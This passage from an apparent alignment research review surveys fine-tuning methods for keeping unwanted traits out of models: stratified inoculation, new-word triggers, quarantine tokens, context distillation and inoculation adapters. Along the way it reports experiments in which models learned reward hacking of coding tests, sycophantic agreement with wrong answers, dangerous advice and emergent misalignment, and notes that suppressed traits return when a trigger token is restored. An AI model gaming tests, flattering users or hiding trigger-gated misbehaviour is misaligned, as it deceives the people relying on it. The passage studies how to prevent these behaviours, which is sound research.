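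For ordinary inoculation, the company adds "You are rude to customers." to all ten prompts, without checking which replies are rude. If this instruction makes the original model rude 90% of the time, training lowers the model's rudeness under the instruction, because only 30% of the training replies are rude. This change should carry over to ordinary prompts, according to the formula that Wichers and colleagues use for choosing prompts. The model was already polite on ordinary prompts, so it should stay polite. The drawback is that the model has learned about the product only while instructed to be rude, and may not use all of that knowledge without the instruction.

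If the company has labels, it can inoculate only the three rude replies. This is close to conditional training, except that neither the good examples nor the requests the model receives after training have a tag. Both methods are then vulnerable to wrong labels, as the table shows.

| Treatment | Training examples that match ordinary use | Rude ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | All ten | 3 of 10 |
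| Good and bad tags, all correct | Those with the good tag | 0 of 7 |
| Good and bad tags, one rude reply tagged good | Those with the good tag | 1 of 8 |
| Good and bad tags, one polite reply tagged bad | Those with the good tag | 0 of 6 |
| Instruction on all ten | None | – |
| Instruction on the three rude replies | Those without the instruction | 0 of 7 |
| Instruction on only two of the rude replies | Those without the instruction | 1 of 8 |

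Mistaking a rude reply for a polite one teaches the model to be rude about one time in eight, while the opposite mistake loses only one good example. Real models don't reproduce proportions this exactly, but Dymkiewicz and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they inoculated only the mixed examples. With perfect labels, their models scored 22.4 out of 100 for the undesired trait under prompts that didn't ask for it. The score rose to 29.7 when 5% of the supposedly clean examples were really mixed, and to 58.9 when half were. When half of the inoculated examples were really clean, the score was 20.1, slightly lower than with perfect labels.

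### Inoculating only the mixed examples

Dymkiewicz and colleagues call their method stratified inoculation prompting. They repeated the clean 5% of each dataset until it made up 25% of training, and gave these examples the varied prompts described earlier. The table compares this method with putting the inoculation prompt on every example. All scores are out of 100, measured under an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt and averaged over three training runs.

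| Undesired trait | Original model | Plain fine-tuning | All inoculated | Stratified | Desired trait, all inoculated | Desired trait, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 27.8 | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| Capital letters | 4.9 | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Poetic style | 7.1 | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 16.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
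| Harmful financial advice | 8.0 | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 22.9 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

The improvement is largest for the three kinds of harmful advice, where ordinary inoculation left most of the trait in place. Emergent misalignment also fell, from 29.3% to 10.6% of answers for the medical data and from 11.0% to 2.1% for the sports data. The exception is the financial data, where the model learned less of the intended technical vocabulary.

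Repeating the clean examples accounts for part of the stratified version's gain over ordinary inoculation, but the prompts also matter. Models that saw the clean examples just as often, but with the inoculation prompt on them too, did better than with ordinary inoculation and worse than with the stratified version.

The clean examples also have to show the desired trait. In one test, 90% of the training answers were in French and capitals, with the inoculation prompt, and the rest were clean. The model scored 69 out of 100 for French when the clean answers were in French without the capitals, but only 2 when they were in neither French nor capitals. The clean examples seem to set the model's default behaviour, much as the good tag does in conditional training. A company that used generic harmless text as its clean examples could therefore lose the skill it wanted to teach.

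Dymkiewicz and colleagues built their clean and mixed answers as matched pairs and introduced labelling errors at random. A real classifier would probably miss subtle cases more often than obvious ones. The method also didn't always match training on clean examples alone. Across the prompts that didn't ask for the trait, the stratified model scored 28.6 for harmful financial advice, compared with 3.9 for the model trained only on clean examples.

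Inoculated models can also still show the trait when prompted for it. The model trained on capitals still wrote about 91% of its letters in capitals when given its inoculation prompt. Replacing some of the inoculated examples with clean ones weakened this roughly in proportion to the number replaced. In another version, the instruction applied only when a password was present, and the models showed much less of the trait when the password was wrong or missing.

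### A new word as the label

Users can easily type an English inoculation prompt, so they can bring the trait back on purpose or by accident. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the prompt with a word that users can't type. They add the word to the model's vocabulary as a new token and teach the model its meaning before fine-tuning. The word needs a meaning because arbitrary text makes a poor inoculation prompt, as Tan and colleagues found with a meaningless trigger string.

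To teach the word, the researchers use about a thousand pairs of answers to the same requests, one answer with the undesired trait and one without. They ask the model questions such as which of two answers contains more of the trait, using the new word as the trait's name. Only the vectors that represent the word change during this stage. During fine-tuning, the word is the entire system prompt for the bad examples. As in the stratified method, clean examples have other prompts, and here they make up half of the training data. Before deployment, the developer deletes the word's vectors. If a user types something that looks like the word, the model receives it as a string of ordinary tokens.

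Africa and Holmes tested this on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, mainly with harmful advice and unpopular tastes. After stratified inoculation, typing the English prompt made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned in the cases where this test was informative, compared with at most 8% with the new word. For Qwen3.6-27B trained on dangerous sports advice, the rate was 32% with stratified inoculation and 0.1% with the new word. Without any such prompt, the two methods suppressed the trait about equally well.

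Teaching the models the token's meaning was necessary. When the researchers skipped this stage and started from a copy of the vectors for "thing", typing "thing" brought the trait back in two of the models almost as strongly as typing the token did.

The method has some clear failures:

- **Sycophancy.** On the greatest-common-divisor problems, the Qwen model agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 17.7% after stratified inoculation and 29.8% with no defence.
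- **Harassment.** A typed request for a mean reply produced more harassment than it did after stratified inoculation, in all three models.
- **Loss of the desired trait.** In the main tests, OLMo-3.1-32B included the historical background it should have learned in only 15% to 49% of answers, compared with about 50% after stratified inoculation.

Results also varied between words trained in the same way, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick a good one in advance. The trait is still in the weights, since putting the word's vectors back restores it. That may be acceptable for a host that keeps control of the model, but not for a developer who publishes the weights. The method also takes more preparation than an ordinary inoculation prompt, because someone has to know what the trait is and collect paired examples of it.

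### Marker and quarantine tokens

Other researchers introduce the label earlier, during pretraining. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, use a marker token to make a model refuse dangerous biology questions without refusing harmless ones. They first continue the model's pretraining on biology papers, with the marker in front of each sentence that scores above a threshold for hazard. Then they fine-tune it on 2,000 dangerous questions, each with two responses. The model learns to give the dangerous answer when the marker comes directly before the response, and to refuse when the marker is absent, as it is in normal use.

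Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. Its average on parts of the general MMLU test fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on the refusals without the marked answers lowered WMDP-Bio to 1.9% but also lowered MMLU to 47.9%, because the model refused many ordinary questions. The dangerous answers apparently help the model recognise which questions to refuse. Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the marked answers were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, although the correlation was moderate (0.54).

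The threshold matters here for the same reason as in conditional training. Marking too much text spreads refusals to harmless biology, while marking too little leaves some dangerous material unmarked. The chosen threshold marked 40.5% of the sentences. The model still refused 30% of ordinary virology questions when it had to write out its answers, compared with 48% for refusal training alone. The method assumes that the provider keeps the weights and controls the tokenizer, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge.

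*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* applies a similar idea to emergent misalignment. The researchers trained Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters, on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about a quarantine mode, named with a new token. According to these documents, an AI may behave badly in this mode, so that researchers can study its failures, but behaves well everywhere else. After teaching the model to hold conversations, they fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in quarantine mode.

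Without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases and had a misalignment rate of 17% on broader tests. For a model with the same system prompts but no quarantine documents, the rates were 49% and 41%. The token's effect therefore depends on what the documents taught. This may explain why the approach worked better than the documents Jose and Stastny used, which praised reward hacking but had no label connecting them to the later training.

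An ordinary inoculation prompt still did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests, with far less preparation. The quarantine documents also needed careful tuning:

- Ten million tokens had little effect, 300 million worked best, and 1.8 billion worked less well than that. The researchers suspect that a model reading so many examples of bad behaviour pays less attention to the condition attached to them.
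- With the same recipe, a 30-billion-parameter model did not benefit consistently. A 550-billion-parameter model became less misaligned in general but still gave risky advice.
- Documents about a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking also reduced misalignment, though by less. Some of the benefit seems to come from having any special mode at all.

The results in reinforcement learning were more favourable. When the reward covered only dangerous advice, the model trained on a mixture of all three document types stayed well behaved outside quarantine mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the reward also covered following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again did better. Prompts that mention a "quarantine" or "sandbox" mode can also bring back the bad behaviour, even without the token.

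### Tags for the strength of oversight

Tagging examples as good or bad requires someone to judge each one correctly. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead tag each example with a description of the evaluator that judged it. After training, they prompt the model for the behaviour that a better evaluator would reward, even if no such evaluator took part in training. The model therefore has to extrapolate from the tags it has seen, which ordinary conditional training doesn't require.

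They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing from four editorial viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt named the viewpoint, and none of the training data was neutral. When the researchers then asked for unbiased writing, 64.8% of the model's paired responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without these labels. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented just under half of the drop caused by the biased training. The model that graded the responses came from the same family as the one that wrote the training data, which may have skewed the grades.

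The other experiment used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing with the user, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If s is spread evenly over this range, agreeing earns as many points on average as telling the truth, so a model that can't see s has no reason to check the sum. The model saw a label showing how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In testing, the label described an evaluator that could not be swayed at all, a case that never occurred in training.

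On average, the false-positive rate, for accepting wrong answers, fell from 47.9% to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Results varied widely between runs, with six of the nine learning to use the label well and three remaining sycophantic. Harris and colleagues did not compare the method with inoculation prompting, and one-digit addition is very different from the tasks companies fine-tune models for. The labels may still be easier to obtain than judgements of individual examples, because a developer often knows which grader or group of reviewers produced a score but not which scores are wrong.

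## Context distillation

Context distillation takes a behaviour that a model shows only under a prompt and trains the model to show it without the prompt, whereas inoculation prompts and tags tie a behaviour to text in the prompt. It usually adds a trait to the weights, but a developer could also suppress a trait by distilling a prompt that forbids it.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced context distillation at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They had made language models behave more like a helpful, honest and harmless assistant by putting 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, before each input. A prompt this long takes up space in the context window and uses computation on every request. Fine-tuning on the conversations has a different effect from prompting with them. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts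 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64.

They therefore trained the model to predict text as the original model would with the conversations in front of it. In the notation used so far, the loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(· | c, x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) )

where c is the prompt, p₀ the original model (the teacher) and p_θ the model in training (the student). D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

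D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

If the teacher refuses a request 90% of the time and the student refuses it 10% of the time, the divergence over those two outcomes is about 1.76. It falls to 0.04 when the student refuses 80% of the time, and to zero when their refusal rates match.

Distillation reduced toxic text about as much as the prompt did. Human raters slightly preferred the prompted models, choosing them about 53% of the time. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. In one experiment, a teacher given a task's instructions scored 43.4 for overlap with reference answers. The student, given only the input, improved from 9.0 to 34.7, so distillation put about three-quarters of the prompt's benefit into the weights.

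### Inoculation in reverse

Suppose the original model writes its own training responses under the prompt c, and a developer then fine-tunes it on them with c still in place. On average, the first update does nothing. The average direction in which training moves the weights is

Σ p₀(y | c, x) · ∇ log p_θ(y | c, x)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log p = ∇p / p, and at the start of training p_θ equals p₀, so the two probabilities cancel:

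Σ ∇p_θ(y | c, x) = ∇ Σ p_θ(y | c, x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, whatever the weights are. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this identity the expected grad-log-prob lemma, and OpenAI's *Extra Material* uses it to simplify policy gradients.

If the developer deletes c from the same examples, the average loss becomes

−Σ p₀(y | c, x) · log p_θ(y | x) = D_KL( p₀(· | c, x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) ) + H

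H is the entropy of the teacher's responses. It doesn't depend on the student's weights, so minimising this loss is the same as minimising the distillation loss. A developer is doing context distillation, intentionally or not, if they have a model answer questions under a prompt, delete the prompt and fine-tune on the answers.

The support-desk example illustrates the size of these effects. Suppose a single weight controls the log-odds of a rude reply. If the model is rude with probability p under the training prompt, and a share q of the training replies are rude, the average push on that weight is q − p. As before, 30% of the old replies are rude, and the model is rude 90% of the time with the instruction and 1% of the time without it. The table gives the push for each combination.

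| Source of the responses | Trained without the prompt | Trained with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Produced without the prompt (the old replies) | Ordinary fine-tuning: +0.29 | Inoculation prompting: −0.60 |
| Produced with the prompt (the model's own replies) | Context distillation: +0.89 | Training on matching prompts: 0 |

Context distillation removes the prompt between writing the responses and training on them, while inoculation adds one at that point. If a model trains on its own responses with the same prompt still in place, the expected change is zero. This agrees with the formula that Wichers and colleagues use for choosing prompts, in which nothing changes if the data show exactly as much of the trait as the prompt already elicits. Inoculation therefore needs data from another source, because a model trained this way on its own responses would learn neither the undesired trait nor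 the desired one.

The update is zero only on average, so a small set of sampled responses can still change the weights by chance. *Conditional misalignment* includes experiments that train models under an inoculation prompt on their own responses and on another model's. In reinforcement learning, the model does learn when the prompts match, because the grader's scores give some responses more weight than others. If every response earned the same score, the average update would again be zero.

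The prompt-swapping method of Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues combines context distillation with inoculation. The model generates responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. Training this way distils the first prompt and uses the second as an inoculation, and both effects should reduce misbehaviour under ordinary prompts.

Doing the opposite can teach a model to cheat even from honest answers. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini was given coding problems with one incorrect visible test. With a system prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests at any cost, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, 146 of them, and checked them by hand. Fine-tuning on these solutions increased hacking when the system prompt was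 deleted and reduced it when the prompt was kept. The reduction is consistent with the table, since the data contained less hacking than the prompt elicits.

The likely reason is that the examples included the model's reasoning. In half of the reasoning passages the model mentioned the test cases, and in about a third it said it intended to pass them, even though the final code was honest. Nobody tested this explanation by training on the code alone. The result also depended on the model. GPT-4.1, which already hacked often, hacked less after training on these examples without the prompt, though still more than when the prompt was kept. A company that generates its training data under a loose prompt may therefore pass on some of the prompt's effect even after filtering the answers carefully.

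### Training on the student's own responses

In the versions described so far, the teacher writes the text or the text comes from a fixed collection. The student may then do badly after mistakes of its own that the teacher would never have made. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the responses without the prompt. The teacher reads each response with the prompt in front of it and gives its own probabilities for every next token. The student then minimises

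D_KL( p_θ(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p₀(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

averaged over the tokens of its response. The two models have changed places inside the divergence. The original order penalises a student for missing things the teacher would write, and this order penalises it for writing things the teacher considers unlikely. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which distils a written safety policy, gives this as the reason to prefer the new order for safety training, where the aim is to stop certain responses and not to reproduce every acceptable one.

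Ye and colleagues tested this with prompts that help a model classify harmful content. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct classified 30.7% of the test examples correctly without the prompt and 69.5% with it. After on-policy distillation, it reached 83.1% without the prompt, about the same as with the older method (83.3%). On two larger models, the on-policy version was better by one or two points. So a student can do better than its teacher, probably because it also gets practice at the task. These tests measured how well models recognise harmful content, which is a different skill from not producing it.

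### Distilling a prompt against a trait

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to suppression. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, given one prompt that encourages it to refuse harmful requests and a different prompt that encourages it to help with harmless ones. The method therefore needs each request to be labelled harmful or harmless, but it needs no labels on the responses.

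To choose the refusal prompt, they wrote 30 candidates and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer from the original model into a safe one. They then trained three models with three of the prompts, whose rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In each model, prompts with higher rates led to fewer harmful answers after training. This is the opposite of the rule for inoculation prompts, which is to choose the instruction that elicits the trait most strongly. Three prompts per model is a small test, but the measurement takes little compute.

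Most of the difference between teacher and student was in the first ten tokens of the response, where a model starts either to comply or to refuse. This may explain why, as *EOPSA* (2026) reports, the teacher's guidance on later tokens stops being useful once the student has begun an unsafe answer. The prompt also changes the teacher's style, and part of the student's training goes into copying that style.

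Changes in style can be a serious side effect. According to *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), a safety constitution (a written set of principles) makes the teacher's answers too short and too cautious, and distillation exaggerates both problems. The paper proposes preparing the teacher first, partly by training it on the model's original answers with the constitution added to the prompt, so that it keeps its usual style when the constitution is present. This training belongs in the same cell of the table above as inoculation prompting, because the answers were generated without the prompt but the training includes it.

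A prompt that works well may still be hard to distil. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote constitutions describing an agent that prefers modest, reliable gains to large gambles. All four of their models followed the constitutions when prompted. After distillation, the two Gemma models roughly matched their prompted teachers on the main tests, while the two Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best Qwen students did better than their teachers. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which the researchers had not intended.

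### Before the customer's training

A host could distil a prompt such as "never flatter the user" into its model once, then fine-tune every customer's model from that version. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by distilling a prompt against a trait and then fine-tuning the model on data that teach the trait.

There are two reasons to expect little from context distillation in supervised fine-tuning. First, in the one-number illustration of steering, plain training ends at the value that fits the data, wherever the model starts, and distillation would change only the starting point. Second, distillation would make the undesired answers less likely before training, whereas an inoculation prompt makes them more likely. In the earlier example of a malicious answer, plain training had to raise the log probability by about 6.2. If distillation first made that answer ten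 times rarer, training would have to raise it by about 8.5, and so would teach the model more of the trait.

Distilled behaviour can be replaced. Snell and colleagues taught a model to link index numbers to tasks, then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. With varied training inputs, the model scored 70% on the new links and only 16% when given the wrong number. They overwrote the earlier training on purpose, so the result doesn't show how quickly this would happen by accident.

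The closest test of whether distilled behaviour survives later fine-tuning is *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026). Shang, Zhang and colleagues distilled safe behaviour into SmolLM2-1.7B, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. The teachers were separate models, not prompted copies of the student. One had learned safety only after pretraining, as most chat models do. The other, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned it during pretraining, from web text rewritten to be safer. All the models in the table also received standard safety training. The table shows the average share of harmful requests each model fulfilled across four benchmarks.

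| Model | Before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Distilled from the teacher made safe after pretraining | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| Distilled from SafeLM, on SafeLM's responses | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Distilled from SafeLM, on the student's own responses | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| SafeLM itself | 0.16% | 0.80% |

All the students looked safe before the mathematics training, but only one stayed reasonably safe afterwards. A prompted copy of an ordinary model probably resembles the less durable teacher, since a prompt can only bring out what the model has already learned. The best student's advantage shrank when the researchers replaced some of the mathematics with harmful answers. On a separate set of unsafe questions, it gave harmful answers 21.4% of the time after pure mathematics training, compared with 38.4% for standard safety training.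 With 10% harmful data the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards they were about equal. A customer's file may be well above that level, with the undesired trait in every example.

Distillation could work better with reinforcement learning, because a grader can't reward a hack that the model never tries. If distillation made hacks rare enough, a short training run might finish before one appeared. This too is untested, and a single rewarded hack could start to undo the protection.

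### After the customer's training

Distilling after the customer's fine-tuning keeps that training from overwriting the protection. The teacher would be a copy of the customer's finished model with the prompt that forbids the trait, and the student would be the same model without the prompt. The host would need to name the trait and have a supply of realistic requests, but wouldn't need to label or edit the customer's data.

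Context distillation depends on the prompt still suppressing the trait after fine-tuning. In the experiments by Wichers and colleagues, safety instructions added only at test time usually suppressed traits less than inoculation did. A teacher that still shows the trait will pass some of it on to the student. Distillation would also remove the trait from a model whose owner wanted to keep it. There seems to be no direct comparison with inoculation or steering on the same data.

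A host might also want to leave the forbidding prompt in place for extra safety, but this can make a distilled model worse. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) restored the original prompt after distillation in 14 combinations of models and tasks, including medical questions, games and mathematics. In eight of them, accuracy fell and the prompt often turned correct answers into wrong ones. The distillation loss only covers what the student does without the prompt, so the student's behaviour with the prompt can drift. The researchers added a second term to the loss that keeps the prompted answers close to the unprompted ones. This reduced the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points.

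Distilling separately for every customer would be expensive. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) use synthetic documents to train a LoRA adapter or a steering vector to make a model follow a constitution. They can train it on a base model, attach it to the finished chat version without further training, and adjust its strength while the model is in use. It made models harder to jailbreak, but greater strength also made them less willing to help with harmless requests. A host could perhaps attach one adapter to many customers' models, but a model fine-tuned on data full of the undesired trait would be a harder test than the developer's own chat version.

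## Frozen adapters that carry the unwanted trait

During training, a frozen LoRA adapter that carries the unwanted trait serves the same purpose as an inoculation prompt or a persona vector. But because the adapter was trained on examples of the trait, it can carry behaviour that the original model won't or can't produce on request.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, tried this two years before inoculation prompting was named. They trained a LoRA, called a security vector, on 100 harmful answers, froze it, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with it attached. After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 other harmful answers, 55% of the model's responses to harmful requests got the worst possible rating from a judge model. After fine-tuning with the security vector, none did. When the training data also included invented biographies of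 100 people, the model trained with the security vector still memorised them perfectly and remained safe.

This test was fairly easy because each example was either harmful or useful, so the method never had to separate two traits in the same answer. Riché and colleagues address that harder problem with what they call inoculation adapters.

### The three steps

1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the undesired trait.
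2. Attach this inoculation adapter to the original model and freeze it. Add a new task adapter and train only that one, on data that show both traits.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and serve the model with the task adapter alone.

During the second step, each adapted weight matrix is

W′ = W + BᵤAᵤ + BₜAₜ

where u marks the inoculation adapter and t the task adapter. Only Bₜ and Aₜ change. The deployed model uses W + BₜAₜ.

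Because the inoculation adapter already supplies the trait, training should put less pressure on the task adapter to learn it. In most of the experiments by Riché and colleagues, the loss at the start of task training was lower with the inoculation adapter attached, so "explaining away" describes this method better than it describes strong steering. They also suggest a second mechanism, in which whatever the task adapter still learns about the trait may depend on the inoculation adapter and stop working without it. The same can happen to the desired trait.

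### Learning French from dangerous sports advice

In one experiment, the researchers tried to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in French without making it broadly misaligned. They had GPT-4.1 translate 5,000 answers from a dataset of dangerous extreme sports advice into French. Fine-tuning on this dataset normally causes emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 also wrote harmless French answers, which they used to train a comparison model.

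The inoculation adapter needed examples of misalignment without the French. To make them, the researchers took 5,000 conversations from UltraChat, a general collection that isn't about sports, and had Qwen3-32B rewrite the answers to be egregiously misaligned. They removed refusals and answers that showed too little of the trait, and limited how many answers could begin with the same five words, presumably to keep the adapter from just learning a stock opening.

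They trained the inoculation adapter on these answers for one epoch and froze it. Then they trained the task adapter on the French sports advice with the same settings and removed the inoculation adapter. To test for misalignment, they asked the finished model the 48 open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues had written in advance, not the much-used set of eight. They asked each question ten times. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it above 50 out of 100 for coherence and above 70 for harmfulness.

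The inoculation adapter reduced misalignment more than the best of three inoculation prompts did, and the model answered in French about as often.

### Adding gates

The basic inoculation adapter is fully on for every token, so the task adapter learns everything in its presence and may depend on it afterwards. To reduce this dependence, Riché and colleagues added gates that can turn the inoculation adapter down. For a token with activation x, a layer's gate is

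g(x) = σ(Gx + b)

where training sets G and b, and σ turns each value into a number between 0 and 1. An adapter of rank 32 has 32 components, and g holds one number for each. The inoculation adapter then contributes

Bᵤ(g(x) ⊙ Aᵤx)

where ⊙ multiplies each component by its own gate value. All gates start half open. They learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so that they can adjust before it has learned much.

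A second version, with complementary gates, also turns down the task adapter wherever the inoculation adapter is active:

Bᵤ(g(x) ⊙ Aᵤx) + Bₜ((1 − g(x)) ⊙ Aₜx)

If a gate value is 0.8, the inoculation component runs at 80% strength and the matching task component at 20%. After training, the developer also removes the gates, so the task adapter runs at full strength for the first time. That may be partly why this version keeps more of the desired trait.

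When a gate turns down the inoculation adapter, more of the undesired trait is left for the task adapter to learn. In the experiments, gated models kept more of the desired trait but also showed more of the undesired trait, and more prompts unexpectedly brought the undesired trait back.

A reader commenting on a companion post, *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, suggested letting the inoculation adapter keep learning slowly instead of freezing it. According to the reply, an earlier trial of this in one set-up had added little suppression of the unwanted trait and caused a significant loss of the desired one.

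### The comparison across nine set-ups

Riché and colleagues compared the three versions with other methods on nine pairs of traits. The inoculation adapter's training data always came from a different source than the task data.

| Model | Desired trait | Undesired trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
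| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | Technical terminology | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | French | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Promoting products | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Capital letters | Hate speech |
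| Gemma-2-27B (base) | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

Besides inoculation prompting and preventative steering, they tested two methods that don't supply the trait at all. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the undesired concept from the activations during training, so that the task adapter can't build on it. To find the concept, the researchers compared activations with and without the inoculation adapter and took the five main directions of difference at each of three layers. A judge model read text that strongly activated each direction and decided whether it represented the trait. Training then replaced h with

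h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the chosen directions. This deletes the part of h that lies along those directions, and the gradient can't use them either.

The other method adds a penalty to the loss, λ · D_KL(p_θ ‖ p₀), which grows as the model's predictions on ordinary, unrelated requests move away from the original model's. It can be used without knowing the undesired trait, but it also makes the desired trait less likely to spread beyond the training task. An earlier post, *Selective Generalization*, reports that the penalty worked well in training on bad medical advice, where the goal was to learn the advice without becoming misaligned in general. In the nine set-ups, where the desired trait is supposed to spread, the penalty was the worst method overall.

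To average the results across set-ups, the researchers rescaled the scores in each one so that the original model scored 0 for both traits. For the desired trait, a score of 1 was the level produced by training on clean data. For the undesired trait, it was the level produced by plain fine-tuning on the mixed data.

On average, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed the undesired trait most strongly but kept less of the desired one than prompts or steering did. The gated version kept about as much of the desired trait as steering but suppressed the undesired one more strongly. The version with complementary gates kept about as much of the desired trait as plain fine-tuning and suppressed the undesired one about as much as steering. The three versions therefore formed a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method beat any of them on both measures. Concept ablation and the penalty fell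 behind this frontier.

The confidence intervals around these averages are wide, the ranking varied a lot between set-ups, and each method was run with only one random seed per set-up. Three of the nine set-ups were deliberately hard for inoculation prompting, which favours the adapters. But in each of the four misalignment set-ups, prompting and steering got the best of three attempts, while the inoculation adapter was always the first one trained. The results are good evidence that inoculation adapters work, but they don't establish that the adapters beat steering or a well-chosen prompt in general.

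All nine set-ups used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model would write its responses with the inoculation adapter attached. According to the companion post, this would probably distort what the model tries, as an inoculation prompt does.

### A less favourable test

Africa and Holmes included the basic inoculation adapter when they tested their new-word method on dangerous sports advice. The desired trait was to include some historical background in each answer. The table gives averages over three training runs. Danger was scored from 0 to 100 under prompts that didn't ask for dangerous advice.

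| Method | Danger: Qwen | Danger: Gemma | Danger: OLMo | Background: Qwen | Background: Gemma | Background: OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.7 | 76.9 | 42.5 | 89.7% | 94.5% | 49.5% |
| Inoculation prompt | 28.5 | 19.4 | 42.4 | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| Basic inoculation adapter | 32.1 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 2.5% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Stratified inoculation | 13.7 | 12.4 | 24.4 | 96.2% | 77.0% | 48.5% |
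| GRAFT | 8.4 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 89.2% | 12.7% | 75.7% |

The adapter reduced danger about as much as the prompt on two models and more on the third, but it almost completely prevented the models from learning the desired trait, a much larger loss than in the French experiment. The learning rate may have contributed, since it was only a tenth of the one Riché and colleagues normally used. Africa and Holmes did not test the gated versions. Stratified inoculation did better than the adapter on both measures, although it needs clean examples.

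GRAFT, from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), also puts the trait into removable weights, but it trains them during the task instead of beforehand. It adds two small sets of weights to each layer. Examples flagged as harmful update only one set, which the developer later deletes, and clean examples update both, so the method needs labels. In tests by Africa and Holmes, GRAFT usually suppressed traits better than their own method. However, it also removed much of the desired trait on Gemma and broke down completely in three of 23 combinations of task and model.

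### Traits that no prompt brings out

Inoculation adapters have the clearest advantage with traits that a prompt can't elicit. Riché and colleagues designed three of their set-ups to test this.

**A new skill.** The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 50,000 French answers written in a cipher. The first letter of each word moves forward 7 places in the alphabet, the second 8, and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The shift returns to zero after reaching 20. The model couldn't write in this cipher when asked, so an inoculation prompt had nothing to elicit. They therefore taught the cipher to an inoculation adapter, using about 48,000 general conversations. With all three versions of the adapter, the model then learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training answers never contained a readable French word. The inoculation prompt did not stop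 the model from learning the cipher. But even plain fine-tuning taught the cipher rather poorly, so there was only a weak skill to suppress. The decoded French scored close to 0 after 5,000 examples and a little above 0.20 out of 1 after all 50,000.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses to write hate speech, so the researchers used a version of Qwen3-32B without safety training to produce examples. Inoculation adapters trained on these examples suppressed hate speech in the finished model, but the inoculation prompt did not.

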